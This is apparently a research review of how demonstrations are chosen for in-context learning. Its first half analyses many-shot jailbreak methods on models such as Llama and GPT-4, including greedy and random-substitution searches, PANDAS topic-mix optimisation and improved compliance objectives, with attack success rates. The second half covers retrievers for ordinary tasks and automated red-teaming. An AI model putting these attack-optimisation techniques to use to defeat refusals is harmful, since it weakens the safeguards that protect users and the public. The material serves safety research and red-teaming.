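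Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. For an opening of one token, it is 1 divided by the token's probability, and for longer openings it averages over the tokens. If a one-token opening has a probability of 5%, its perplexity is 20. A candidate that raises the probability to 10% lowers the perplexity to 10, a fall of 50%, while one that raises it to 8% lowers it to 12.5, a fall of 37.5%. The search keeps the first candidate and measures the next fall from 10.

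The search rescores the candidates after every choice, so it partly accounts for the overlap that Zhang and colleagues include in their formula. A near-copy of a demonstration already in the context should lower the perplexity very little. But the search never replaces a demonstration it has chosen, so if A is the best single demonstration but B and C make the best pair, it will take A and miss that pair. Random substitution can replace any demonstration later, though it can also get stuck when an improvement requires two changes at once.

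Greedy search, like random substitution, needs the model's output probabilities. Hua and Wei also had each target model write its own demonstrations, which requires control over the exact text the model receives. They say these requirements make their method harder to use on closed models such as GPT-4.

To choose eight demonstrations, greedy search scores 512 contexts, most of them shorter than the final prompt. Hua and Wei estimate that this takes 2,304 times as much compute as scoring a context with one demonstration. Their estimate for random substitution is 4,096 times as much with four copies per step, and Zheng and colleagues' own setting of eight copies would double that. Greedy search loses its advantage in longer prompts because its compute grows with the square of the number of demonstrations. At Hua and Wei's settings, the two methods use the same amount of compute for 15 demonstrations,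 and greedy search uses twice as much for 31.

### Optimising the mix of topics

Ma and colleagues work with prompts of up to 128 demonstrations. Their pool covers 12 topics, with about 200 questions in each, and they search only for the share of the prompt that each topic should get. This replaces up to 128 choices with 12 numbers that add up to 1.

In each step of their method, adaptive sampling, Ma and colleagues draw demonstrations according to a proposed mix of topics, attack the target model and record the success rate. They choose the next mix by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far to predict the success rate of untried mixes and the uncertainty of each prediction. The search can then try mixes with high predicted success rates and mixes whose predictions are uncertain. It starts with equal shares for all topics, includes five steps of random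 exploration and ends after 50 steps. Ma and colleagues repeat the search for each target model and each topic of target request.

This search needs only the target's text responses and a judge, but every step requires complete answers to long prompts. Ma and colleagues used 400 HarmBench requests and left out the quarter that concern copyright, because the plain attack already succeeded on nearly all of those. If each step attacks every remaining request in its topic once, the search takes 15,000 many-shot prompts per target model. An attacker can reuse the resulting mix for any request on the same topic, whereas the other two methods search again for every request.

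### What the objectives measure

For a fixed opening, likelihood and perplexity rank contexts identically, because perplexity falls whenever likelihood rises. Using the relative fall in perplexity also gives the same ranking within a step, since every candidate starts from the same value. Hua and Wei chose perplexity for numerical convenience. Their method therefore differs from Zheng and colleagues' in the search procedure, the pool and the choice of opening.

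Both objectives can rank contexts even when all of them end in refusal. In that case, the measured success rate is 0% for every topic mix, so Bayesian optimisation has no differences in score to guide its search. However, a measured success rate has the advantage of taking the whole answer into account.

A compliant opening is only a proxy for harmful compliance, because a model can produce the opening and still not answer the request. Writing "opening" for the event that the answer begins as intended,

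Pr(harm) = Pr(opening) · Pr(harm | opening) + Pr(no opening) · Pr(harm | no opening).

Zheng and colleagues' search and Hua and Wei's search optimise only Pr(opening). Suppose one context produces the opening 90% of the time and a harmful answer follows in 10% of those cases, while another produces the opening 50% of the time and a harmful answer follows in 60% of those cases. Both searches would choose the first context, but if the model never gives a harmful answer without the opening, the first succeeds only 9% of the time and the second 30%.

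Hua and Wei's results show that this gap can be very large. In one setup, heavy formatting alone lowered the perplexity of the opening on Llama-2-7B to 1.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 70% per token, but only 0.3% of the responses were harmful. With two, four and eight greedily chosen demonstrations, the harmful share rose to 15.6%, 25.6% and 36.1%, while the relative fall in perplexity stayed at about 20%. The additional demonstrations clearly had an effect that the objective didn't measure.

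Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, studied the same proxy in Zou and colleagues' attack, which optimises individual tokens instead of choosing demonstrations. They labelled 800 responses from four models by hand. When the attack reached a lower loss, direct refusals were rarer, but incomplete and off-target answers were more common, and more than 80% of attempts still failed. Most attempts failed even when they forced the model to begin with the compliant opening, which reduces the loss to zero. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) similarly describes models repeating a generic compliant opening and then refusing.

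Zhu and colleagues replaced the standard opening with ones that the target model produced readily and usually followed with a full answer. This raised the attack's success rate on Llama-3 from 16% to 70%, which suggests that improving the objective can help at least as much as improving the search.

A fixed opening can also exclude contexts that would work. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the standard objective for token-level attacks imposes two unnecessary constraints. The objective requires a particular opening even if the model would naturally start a harmful answer differently. It also scores every token of a long target sentence, so an unimportant difference in wording or layout near the end counts as a failure.

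The team optimised prompts on 20 HarmBench requests and tested them on the benchmark's standard set of 200. Relaxing the scoring of later tokens and removing the demand for an unnatural opening together raised the average success rate on Llama-3-8B from 31.5% to 85.2%. Removing only the demand for an unnatural opening raised it to 51.0%, while relaxing only the scoring lowered it to 25.8%. Prompts optimised without either constraint also worked better on other models than the original ones did. Part of the gain may come from guidance the team added to the prompt rather than from the changed objective.

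This criticism applies only partly to demonstrations. The searches by Zheng and colleagues and by Hua and Wei use one-word openings, so they have very few later tokens to constrain. The demonstrations also show the model the desired opening, which makes it less unnatural. But this could make the other problem worse, since a model may copy the opening as formatting and still refuse, as Llama-3.1-8B did with Dai and Patel's neutral label.

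One possible remedy is to shortlist prompts with the proxy and then test them on real responses. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) does this for token-level attacks. Shortlisting the 100 prompts with the lowest loss gave a success rate of only about 78%, because many were near-copies of one another. A shortlist split evenly between low-loss prompts and prompts from different stages of the search reached 86%.

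Measured success also has a weakness, because it depends on the judge. Ma and colleagues used a classifier that checks whether a response contains harmful content. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) points out that this check doesn't distinguish a new answer from material the model repeats from the prompt. A many-shot prompt contains a lot of such material, so a search guided by this judge could favour contexts that encourage copying.

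### Selection in short prompts

The cleanest results from Zheng and colleagues compare random demonstrations with demonstrations chosen by random substitution, with the number of shots and the formatting held fixed. These are success rates on 50 AdvBench requests according to a judge model:

| Target and formatting | Shots | Random | Random substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, added formatting | 2 | 0% | 58% |
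| Llama-2-7B, added formatting | 4 | 26% | 96% |
| Llama-2-7B, added formatting | 8 | 38% | 96% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version), plain formatting | 1 | 40% | 64% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version), plain formatting | 2 | 44% | 70% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version), added formatting | 1 | 60% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version), added formatting | 2 | 58% | 86% |

On Llama-2, four selected demonstrations worked far better than eight random ones. On GPT-4, choosing a better single demonstration added 24 percentage points. Combination and order can't explain a gain from one demonstration, so individual demonstrations must differ substantially in how well they work for a given request. Wei and colleagues' theory doesn't account for such differences.

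Good sets of demonstrations were not particularly rare. With eight shots on Llama-2, a pool of 32 demonstrations was enough for a success rate above 90%. Pool size mattered more with two shots, where the rate rose from about 25% to 62% as the pool grew. The gains levelled off between 256 and 512 demonstrations.

Zheng and colleagues found that neither search nor formatting alone reliably broke the refusals of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, but the two together did. On OpenChat-3.5, Starling-LM-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, either one was enough for success rates of nearly 100%. Selection therefore has no fixed share of the success in these cases. On the three weaker models, almost all of the measured gain comes from whichever technique is added first.

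A random baseline of this kind is also rather easy to beat, because the search compares about a thousand contexts before choosing one, while random selection uses whatever it draws. A stricter comparison would let random selection try as many contexts as the search does and keep any that produced a harmful answer. That would show whether the search does better because the proxy guides it well or because it tries many contexts.

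Hua and Wei compared all three options on six models. In the table below, every prompt with demonstrations has eight of them, written by the target model itself, and all prompts use the same moderate amount of added formatting. The figures are the share of all responses to 50 AdvBench requests that a classifier judged harmful, with 16 responses per request:

| Target | No demonstrations | Random | Random substitution | Greedy |
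|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.4% | 3.4% | 9.6% | 16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3% | 32.1% | 37.0% | 55.7% |
| Starling-LM-7B | 53.8% | 52.4% | 55.5% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.9% | 59.5% | 63.6% | 83.5% |
| OpenChat-3.6-8B | 83.5% | 87.4% | 85.6% | 91.8% |

Greedy search outperformed random selection by 4 to 24 percentage points. Random substitution outperformed it by at most 6 points and did slightly worse on OpenChat. The greedy figures for the last four models are averages over four runs, which typically varied by one to three points, so several of the differences between random substitution and random selection could be noise.

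On Llama-3-8B, two random demonstrations were worse than none. They made the compliant opening less likely and lowered the share of requests with at least one harmful response from 34% to 18%. With two greedily chosen demonstrations, the share rose to 48%.

Hua and Wei's results for random substitution are hard to reconcile with those of Zheng and colleagues. On Llama-2 with eight demonstrations, Zheng and colleagues report an improvement from 38% to 96%. Hua and Wei report an improvement from 4% to 6% of requests, even though they count a request as answered if any of 16 responses is harmful. The two teams used different demonstrations, openings, formatting and request wording, and Hua and Wei tested half as many candidates per search step. The benefit of a search method evidently depends a lot on the rest of the setup.

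Hua and Wei's baseline, random substitution, may have been weaker than it needed to be. With two demonstrations, it scored 512 contexts and greedy search scored only 128 from the same pool, but greedy search still found contexts with lower perplexity on Llama-2. Greedy search's lead in the table may therefore partly reflect how Hua and Wei ran the comparison.

Greedy search also has no rule for stopping early. Starling-LM-7B gave a harmful response 85% of the time with two selected demonstrations, compared with 72% with eight. A selector that stopped once more demonstrations no longer helped would have done better here, although perplexity alone might not be enough to identify that point.

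The success rate on Llama-2 increased with the number of candidates the search tried per step and levelled off at about 128. It hardly changed when Hua and Wei excluded even moderately similar requests from the context, so the search wasn't simply finding demonstrations that nearly contained the answer. This also suggests that, at least on this model, a strong demonstration doesn't have to closely match the target request.

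Hua and Wei report higher headline rates, with at least one harmful response for 90% of requests on Llama-2 and 94% on Llama-3, but these come from a setup with heavier formatting. On Llama-3, that formatting without any demonstrations reached 80% by the same measure. They report no result for this setup with random demonstrations, so it is unknown how much selection contributed to the headline rates.

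### Selection in long prompts

Ma and colleagues isolated the effect of their topic search on Llama-3.1-8B. Their full method, PANDAS, also changes the wording of the demonstrated conversations in two ways. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one of three attempts produced a response that the classifier judged harmful:

| Benchmark | Shots | Standard attack | Topic search only | Wording changes only | All of PANDAS |
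|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 32 | 31.9% | 43.1% | 50.0% | 61.4% |
| AdvBench | 64 | 45.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% | 74.2% |
| AdvBench | 128 | 41.9% | 48.3% | 51.0% | 57.7% |
| HarmBench | 32 | 38.3% | 43.8% | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| HarmBench | 64 | 43.0% | 47.3% | 56.3% | 64.3% |
| HarmBench | 128 | 40.3% | 45.5% | 48.5% | 55.0% |

The topic search alone added 4 to 11 percentage points to the standard attack, which draws equally on all topics. It added 6.5 to 17 points to an attack that already had the wording changes. In the 64-shot test on AdvBench, PANDAS gained 29 points overall. Selection accounts for 8 of those points if it is added before the wording changes, and 17 if it is added after them. In either order, it helped on both benchmarks and at every length.

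With the best topic mix, the attack did about as well on AdvBench using 32 demonstrations as the standard attack did using 128. A good mix could therefore let an attacker use a much shorter prompt. The effect is still much smaller than the largest gains that Zheng and colleagues report for short prompts, perhaps because choosing a topic mix is much coarser than choosing individual demonstrations.

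Ma and colleagues don't mention using separate requests to tune the mix and to test it. If they used the same ones, the measured gain will include some luck, because the search picks the best of 50 noisy results.

For the other four models in their main experiments, Ma and colleagues report results only for the complete attack, so the share of the improvement due to the topic search is unknown. On AdvBench, for example, the success rate rose from 51% to 99% for OpenChat-3.6-8B with 64 demonstrations, and from 11% to 16% for Qwen2.5-7B with 128 demonstrations.

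The same paper also tests a version of Zheng and colleagues' attack extended to long prompts. It includes random substitution and added formatting, and its search is meant to make a typical refusal opening less likely. On Llama-3.1-8B, its success rates on 50 AdvBench requests almost matched the standard attack's with 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations. With 128, it reached 60%, compared with 42% for the standard attack. On Qwen2.5-7B, the extension made practically no difference at any length.

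This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, and formatting that worked on older models may not have suited newer ones. Still, it suggests that the large gains on Llama-2 may not carry over to longer prompts and later models. A search with a fixed budget also has fewer chances to improve each position as the prompt grows. With 128 steps and 128 positions, it can accept at most one replacement per position on average.

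Kim and colleagues cast doubt on choosing demonstrations by topic. They filled prompts with demonstrations from one of six topics, such as privacy or cybersecurity, and found no topic with a strong or consistent advantage. They also compared prompts of the same length that contained different numbers of demonstrations, and found that the success rate depended largely on the prompt's length in tokens and much less on the number of demonstrations.

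These findings are compatible with the gains in PANDAS. Kim and colleagues tested only 50 requests, so a difference of 4 percentage points amounts to two requests and is easy to miss. Their role-play instruction may also have produced some of the effect that well-chosen demonstrations would otherwise have had. And they compared single topics, while Ma and colleagues optimised a mix for each kind of request. But if very long prompts weaken a model's safeguards through length alone, any method of selecting demonstrations will help less there.

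## How are neural networks trained to select demonstrations for ordinary tasks?

A trained selector learns in advance, from many comparisons, which demonstrations help with which inputs, unlike the searches by Zheng and colleagues and by Hua and Wei. Researchers developed these selectors for harmless tasks such as classifying reviews and answering questions, where each training example comes with a correct answer. A separate and much smaller body of research uses them for safety testing.

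### Learning from a language model's feedback

The usual alternative to choosing demonstrations at random is to choose ones similar to the input. BM25, a standard search-engine formula, scores two texts by the words they share, with more weight on rare words. SBERT is a neural network that turns sentences into vectors (lists of numbers) so that sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors. Neither method measures whether a demonstration helps a model answer correctly.

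*Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning* (Rubin, Herzig and Berant, 2021) uses a language model to measure how much a demonstration helps it produce the correct answer. The paper's method, EPR, takes a training example with input x and correct answer y, and uses BM25 to find 50 candidate demonstrations with similar answers. It places each candidate alone before x, and a language model with frozen weights computes the probability of y. The five candidates that make y most probable become positive examples, and the five that make it least probable become negative ones.

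EPR then trains two encoders, networks that turn text into vectors. E_X reads the new input, and E_P reads a demonstration, including its answer. The score of demonstration d for input x is the dot product of the two vectors, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results:

sim(x, d) = E_X(x) · E_P(d).

The demonstration vectors don't depend on x, so EPR computes them once for the whole pool. For a new input, it only runs E_X and looks up the demonstrations with the highest scores.

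Training adjusts both encoders to reduce a contrastive loss,

loss = −ln [ exp(sim(x, d⁺)) / ( exp(sim(x, d⁺)) + Σ exp(sim(x, dⱼ⁻)) ) ],

where d⁺ is a positive example and the dⱼ⁻ are negatives. One negative comes from the low-scoring candidates for the same input. The others are demonstrations that belong to other inputs in the same training batch.

Suppose the task is to label the mood of a short message, and the input is from a student who expects to fail an exam, so the correct label is "negative". Demonstration A is another gloomy message about an exam, B is a cheerful message about passing one, and C is about the weather. In this invented example, the frozen model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 after A, 0.4 after B and 0.6 after C, so A is the positive example. If the input's vector is (2, 1) and the demonstrations' vectors are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the scores are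 3, 2 and 1. A's share of the exponentiated scores is 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. If training changes the scores to 4, 1 and 0, A's share rises to 0.94 and the loss falls to 0.07. A word-matching formula might well choose B because it is also about an exam, but the frozen model's feedback trains the encoders to lower B's score for this input.

Rubin, Herzig and Berant tested EPR with GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, on three tasks that involve translating sentences into formal commands or steps. On a set of instructions for a digital assistant, the model produced exactly the right command 7% of the time with random demonstrations, 49% with SBERT, 53% with BM25 and 64% with EPR. Most of the improvement over random choice therefore came from similarity alone. EPR also beat BM25 on the other two tasks, by 6 and 8 percentage points.

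### Distilling a reward model

EPR's labels record only whether a candidate was near the top or the bottom, which loses information. In *Learning to Retrieve In-Context Examples for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and Wei (2023) tried to keep more of that information with a three-stage method called LLM-R.

1. BM25 retrieves candidates for each training input, and a frozen LLaMA-7B ranks them by the log-probability of the correct answer.
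2. A reward model learns this ranking. It reads the input, the correct answer and a candidate together and returns a single score. A contrastive loss trains it to score a top-ranked candidate above several low-ranked ones.
3. A retriever learns to imitate the reward model, a process called distillation.

The last stage is necessary because the reward model can't select demonstrations for a new input. It needs the correct answer, which is unknown, and it would have to read every demonstration in the pool alongside the input. Like EPR, the retriever computes separate vectors for inputs and demonstrations, but it uses one encoder for both. It scores each demonstration by the cosine similarity of the two vectors (their dot product after scaling each to length 1) divided by a constant.

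The retriever's loss is

loss = α · (contrastive loss) + KL(p_reward ‖ p_retriever),

where α is a weight and the KL divergence measures how far the retriever's probabilities for the candidates are from the reward model's. If the reward model assigns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three candidates, the retriever learns to do roughly the same. It therefore also learns that the second candidate is better than the third, which matters when it has to pick eight. The trained retriever can then supply better candidates for another round of training. A second round helped slightly and a third did not.

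The reward model raises the average score only slightly. LLM-R averaged 65.7 after one round, compared with 65.2 when Wang and colleagues trained the retriever to match LLaMA's scores directly and 64.9 when they used the contrastive loss alone. They attribute the difference to LLaMA's raw scores, which are tightly bunched for some inputs and widely spread for others.

### Doing without the reward model

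Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *TDR*, removed the reward model and connected the retriever to the language model's feedback with a simpler loss,

loss = −Σ P(d | x) · ln p(y | x, d).

P(d | x) is the retriever's probability of choosing candidate d, computed from dot products, and p(y | x, d) is the frozen model's probability of the correct answer when d is in its prompt. In the exam example, the initial scores give A, B and C probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the loss is 0.34. It would fall to 0.11 if the retriever always chose A. This loss is lowest when all the probability is on the best candidate, whereas LLM-R's distillation term trains the retriever to match a whole distribution over candidates.

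TDR also handles pools that mix many tasks. A demonstration from another task may use similar words but show the wrong kind of answer, so TDR gives it a very low score. These low scores would obscure the smaller differences between demonstrations from the right task, so TDR computes the loss separately for inputs with and without candidates from other tasks.

Both teams used the same 30 tasks, with eight demonstrations per prompt and LLaMA-7B as the model. The pool for LLM-R held about 6.3 million examples. The scores are averages of each task's usual measure, mostly accuracy:

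| Tasks | Random | SBERT | EPR | LLM-R | TDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 57.9 | 62.1 | 63.5 | 66.5 | 68.3 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 50.9 | 57.5 | 64.3 | 72.5 | 71.0 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 56.6 | 64.1 | 65.1 | 71.5 | 81.9 |
| Questions without a source text | 40.4 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 48.7 | 55.1 |
| Questions about a given passage | 58.1 | 60.6 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 64.3 |
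| What does a pronoun refer to? | 67.2 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 70.4 | 69.1 |

On average, LLM-R beat random choice by 8.6 points and SBERT by 4.4, and TDR beat LLM-R by 1.8. TDR scored below LLM-R in four of the nine task categories, although Chen, Huang and colleagues describe its improvement as consistent across all datasets. Most of TDR's lead comes from the paraphrase category and the two question-answering categories.

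The benefit of training also depends heavily on the task. LLM-R gained almost 22 points over random choice on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but less than one point on answering questions about a passage. It did worse than random choice on SQuAD, one of the passage-question datasets. Many SQuAD questions share a passage, so LLM-R often retrieved demonstrations with little variety. Wang and colleagues also found smaller gains on most tasks that depend on reasoning or memorised facts, which a demonstration can't easily supply.

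### What do trained selectors learn?

In *Unraveling the Mechanics of Learning-Based Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied what training adds to EPR's retriever. They compared its vectors with those from each layer of the original BERT, the 12-layer text encoder it is built on. BERT's lower layers mostly represent wording, its middle layers grammar, and its top layers meaning. The layers closest to the trained retriever varied by task. For translating English into shell commands, the retriever relied more on wording, and BM25 also beat BERT's meaning-based similarity on that task. Training seems to find the mix of similarity in wording, grammar and meaning that suits each task.

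Demonstrations that raise the probability of the correct answer tend to have similar answers, so the contrastive loss pulls inputs towards demonstrations that share their answer. After training, EPR's retriever had in effect partly learned to do the task. It chose demonstrations whose answers resembled the correct one more often than similarity-based methods did, even though it never saw the correct answer.

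Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by training a retriever to predict answers from the task's own labelled data, with no feedback from a language model. They used GPT-Neo to answer the questions, with up to 20 demonstrations:

| Selection | Five classification tasks | Five text-generation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.7% | 13.6% |
| BM25 | 47.5% | 46.5% |
| EPR | 55.7% | 53.4% |
| Retriever trained to predict answers | 61.1% | 48.8% |

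On classification, a retriever trained to predict the answer chose better demonstrations than EPR, which learns from the language model's feedback. This makes the gains on classification less impressive, since a retriever that can guess the label could have given the label itself. On text generation, EPR still did better, so the feedback probably contains information beyond the likely answer. But learning from feedback doesn't always help. On one set of commonsense questions, accuracy was 42% with random demonstrations, 39% with EPR's, and 48% with those chosen by the retriever trained to predict answers.

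EPR's retriever also transferred poorly between tasks. When Liu and colleagues trained it on one task and used it on another, it generally did worse than a blend of BERT layers that needed no labels. LLM-R transferred better. On four datasets that Wang and colleagues had kept out of training, it averaged 81.7, compared with 75.5 for random choice and 76.3 for the best untrained retriever. But LLM-R had been trained on many tasks, including some closely related to the new ones.

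Poor transfer matters because collecting feedback for one task can take hundreds of thousands of language-model queries. In *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, Song, Li and Xu (2026) replaced this feedback with predictions from Jev, a type of model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of options. They retrieved the 20 demonstrations most similar to an input and used Jev to predict whether each would be useful. With eight demonstrations, this raised average accuracy on five classification datasets by 3.3 to 6.3 percentage points over similarity alone, depending on the version of Jev and the language model that used the demonstrations. Running Jev on every candidate is slow, so they also trained a small network to imitate its predictions.

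### Choosing a set instead of single demonstrations

EPR, LLM-R and TDR all score demonstrations individually and select those with the highest scores. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025), citing earlier work on complex tasks, points out that a set chosen this way can leave out something the model needs, even if every demonstration in it is relevant. The same problem arises when harmful demonstrations overlap, because the two that are strongest individually may not make the strongest pair.

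*MemComposer* (2026) lists several methods that choose demonstrations jointly as a set. One, CEIL, uses a probability model that favours demonstrations that are relevant to the input but different from each other. This made little difference in Liu and colleagues' comparison, where CEIL scored 55.8% on the classification tasks, compared with 55.7% for EPR, and 52.2% on text generation, compared with 53.4% for EPR.

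#### Estimating the value of many sets

A more direct approach is to try many sets and see which work. Running a language model on thousands of them is expensive, so Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation*, ran it on a few and estimated the rest. If φ(S, x) is the numerical representation of a prompt with demonstration set S and input x, then the output for a new set is approximately

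f(S, x) ≈ f(S₀, x) + ∇f(S₀, x) · [φ(S, x) − φ(S₀, x)],

where S₀ is a set they have actually run and ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the prompt's representation. They report errors below 1%, but their measure squares the relative error, so an estimated loss was typically off by about 3% to 9%.

Their method with the best average performance estimates the loss for 500 to 2,000 random sets of demonstrations. It gives each demonstration the average loss of the sets that contain it, then selects the demonstrations with the lowest averages. This partly accounts for how demonstrations work together, but it can still miss the best combination. Suppose the pairs AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD have losses of 0.5, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.7. A and B have the lowest averages, at 0.33 each, so the method would choose them, even though AB has a loss of 0.5 and BD has a loss of only 0.1.

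On six datasets with DeepSeek-7B, the method based on averages had a mean F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels, of 85, compared with 66 for random choice and 61 for similarity. A version that added one demonstration at a time, with fresh estimates at each step, reached 81. Similarity did particularly badly at classifying the mood of poems, scoring 26 compared with 55 for random choice. *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) reports that in robot control, choosing similar demonstrations was no better than choosing at random.

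#### Matching the whole training set

In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) select one fixed set of demonstrations for all inputs. They assume that good demonstrations should teach a model what the full training set would. They train a short sequence of artificial token vectors on the task, using a small language model with fixed weights. Before training and after each of ten passes through the data, they record every training example's gradient, which is the direction in which that example would push the vectors.

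The method then looks for the n examples that minimise

‖ average gradient of the full training set − average gradient of the n examples ‖.

The method adds examples one at a time and then tries up to 32 swaps. Because only the average counts, two examples that push in the same direction are useful together only if the full set also pushes strongly that way. The method can therefore avoid redundancy without a separate penalty.

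With 128 demonstrations, this raised the average score on nine datasets from 54.0% with random choice to 58.9% on Llama-3-70B, and from 53.2% to 58.1% on Qwen2.5-72B. Part of the gains came from a large improvement on one dataset, MNLI. Without it, they would be about 3.6 and 3.1 points.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also used a stricter baseline, of a kind missing from the jailbreak searches. They drew five random sets of demonstrations, tested them on a small model and kept the best. On each large model, this set scored about 1.5 points higher than random choice, and gradient matching still beat it by more than 3 points. A version of EPR adapted to choose a fixed set was about a point worse than random choice on Llama and slightly better on Qwen.

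#### Building a sequence by reinforcement learning

A selector can also choose demonstrations one at a time, basing each choice on those already in the prompt. *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations* (Lee, Lin and Diao, 2026) does this for tasks where a model gives an image a numerical rating. Its selector, LSD, starts with the image in the pool most similar to the one being rated, then adds others one by one. After each addition, its reward is the reduction in the model's error. Over many trials, LSD learns to predict the total future reward from each possible choice.

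These are the average errors of Gemma 3 4B with no demonstrations and with eight chosen in different ways, so lower is better:

| Rating | None | Random | Similarity | LSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of a face, in years | 6.10 | 14.86 | 7.61 | 7.05 |
| Image quality (KonIQ-10k) | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Image quality (KADID-10k) | 0.94 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Beauty of a photograph | 1.32 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
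| Attractiveness of a face | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that learned selection is better for factual ratings and similarity-based selection is better for matters of taste. LSD beat similarity-based selection on the first three tasks and lost on the other two. But on age and one of the image-quality tasks, the model did better with no demonstrations, which a comparison of selectors can show only if it includes a prompt without demonstrations.

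The selector hadn't learned a useful order either. When Lee and colleagues shuffled its eight demonstrations, the error fell on two tasks, rose on two and stayed the same on one. An earlier design failed by choosing the same demonstrations for every image. With eight demonstrations, that fixed set gave an average error of 6.42 years on the age task, lower than the finished selector's 7.05, but the finished selector did better with four or 16.

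### Does selection matter less in long prompts?

Even in short prompts, the advantage over random choice can shrink as the number of demonstrations grows. Hao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PULSE*, looked inside the language model for signs that a set of demonstrations was helping. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For 64 training inputs, they compared 32 random sets each and found the features whose activity tracked how much a set helped. They then used those features to rank sets for new inputs. These are the gains in accuracy over a random set, in percentage points, averaged over four classification datasets:

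| Demonstrations | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

A random set of eight demonstrations is more likely than a single random one to include something useful, so a selector has less room to improve on random choice.

*Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared similarity-based and random selection with up to 200 demonstrations on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Where similarity-based selection beat random selection, its advantage levelled off as prompts grew. On three of four datasets, covering inference, mathematics and software tool use, random selection nearly matched similarity-based selection within 200 demonstrations.

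In the remaining dataset, TREC, the task is to sort questions into 50 categories. Performance with similarity-based selection hardly improved after 50 demonstrations, while performance with random selection was still improving between 150 and 200 but hadn't caught up. According to Golchin and colleagues, similarity-based selection levels off because the closest matches enter the prompt first, so each later addition is less similar to the input and closer to a random draw.

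Gradient matching doesn't rank by similarity to the input, but its advantage also mostly shrank. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared it with random choice on Qwen2.5-72B at two prompt lengths:

| Dataset | Gain with 128 demonstrations | Gain with 1,024 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 15.7 points | 3.9 points |
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 1.1 points | 1.5 points |
| Break (splitting questions into steps) | 0.4 points | 0.1 points |
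| SMCalFlow (assistant commands) | 1.9 points | 0.2 points |

A thousand random examples may already contain most of what the model can learn about a task from its prompt. But on MNLI and HellaSwag, both methods scored lower with 1,024 demonstrations than with 128, so a well-chosen shorter prompt worked better.

Selecting demonstrations separately for each input also takes a lot of computation when prompts are long. A model can process a fixed set of demonstrations once, store the intermediate results and reuse them for every input. If the set changes, the model has to process the whole prompt again, and the computation required grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length.

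Golchin and colleagues got around this by choosing only the 20 most similar demonstrations for each input and filling the rest of the prompt with a fixed set, chosen either at random or for variety. This matched or beat the best other method with as little as a tenth of the computation. Zhang, Li and colleagues likewise improved results on most datasets by adding four similar demonstrations to a fixed set of 128. On these tasks, choosing a few demonstrations for each input gave most of the benefit of choosing all of them.

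## Have trained selectors been used to test model safety?

Researchers have used trained selectors to test model safety, but no published paper seems to train a network to choose harmful demonstrations for the target's own prompt. The topic search by Ma and colleagues comes closest, since it uses measured success to tune the contents of that prompt. But it learns only which mix of topics works on a given model and can't score an individual demonstration.

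In automated red-teaming, developers attack a model to find its weaknesses, often using a second language model to write the attacks. Existing selectors choose what goes into this attacker model's prompt, which contains instructions and sometimes examples of earlier attacks. The attacker model uses this material to write a new attack, and the target model receives only that attack.

In this setting, a good example is one that helps the attacker model write an effective attack, rather than one that makes the target more likely to comply when placed in its prompt. The theories about harmful modes and small training steps concern demonstrations in the target's prompt and don't predict which examples will help the attacker model.

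Several systems learn to choose an attack technique instead of examples. *Red-Bandit* (2025) picks among models trained to write different styles of attack, and *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) learns which known jailbreak to apply. *TRAP* (2026) learns which strategy to use and can add a successful earlier attack as an example, but it selects that example by plain similarity.

### Keeping the examples that worked

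*FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) uses the simplest way to learn from feedback, which is to keep whatever succeeded. It gave an instruction and four example prompts to a small attacker model, which wrote a new prompt for an image generator. Two classifiers judged whether the resulting image was unsafe. If it was, the new prompt could replace one of the examples before the next attempt.

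The study compared four rules for updating the examples. Under the queue rule, each successful prompt replaces the oldest example, so the handwritten examples soon disappear and the attacks can drift from their original purpose. The stack rule replaces only the most recent addition. The scoring rule replaces the lowest-scoring example if the new prompt scores higher. The last rule combines scoring with the stack, replacing the most recent addition only if that improves the score or the list has gone too long without a change.

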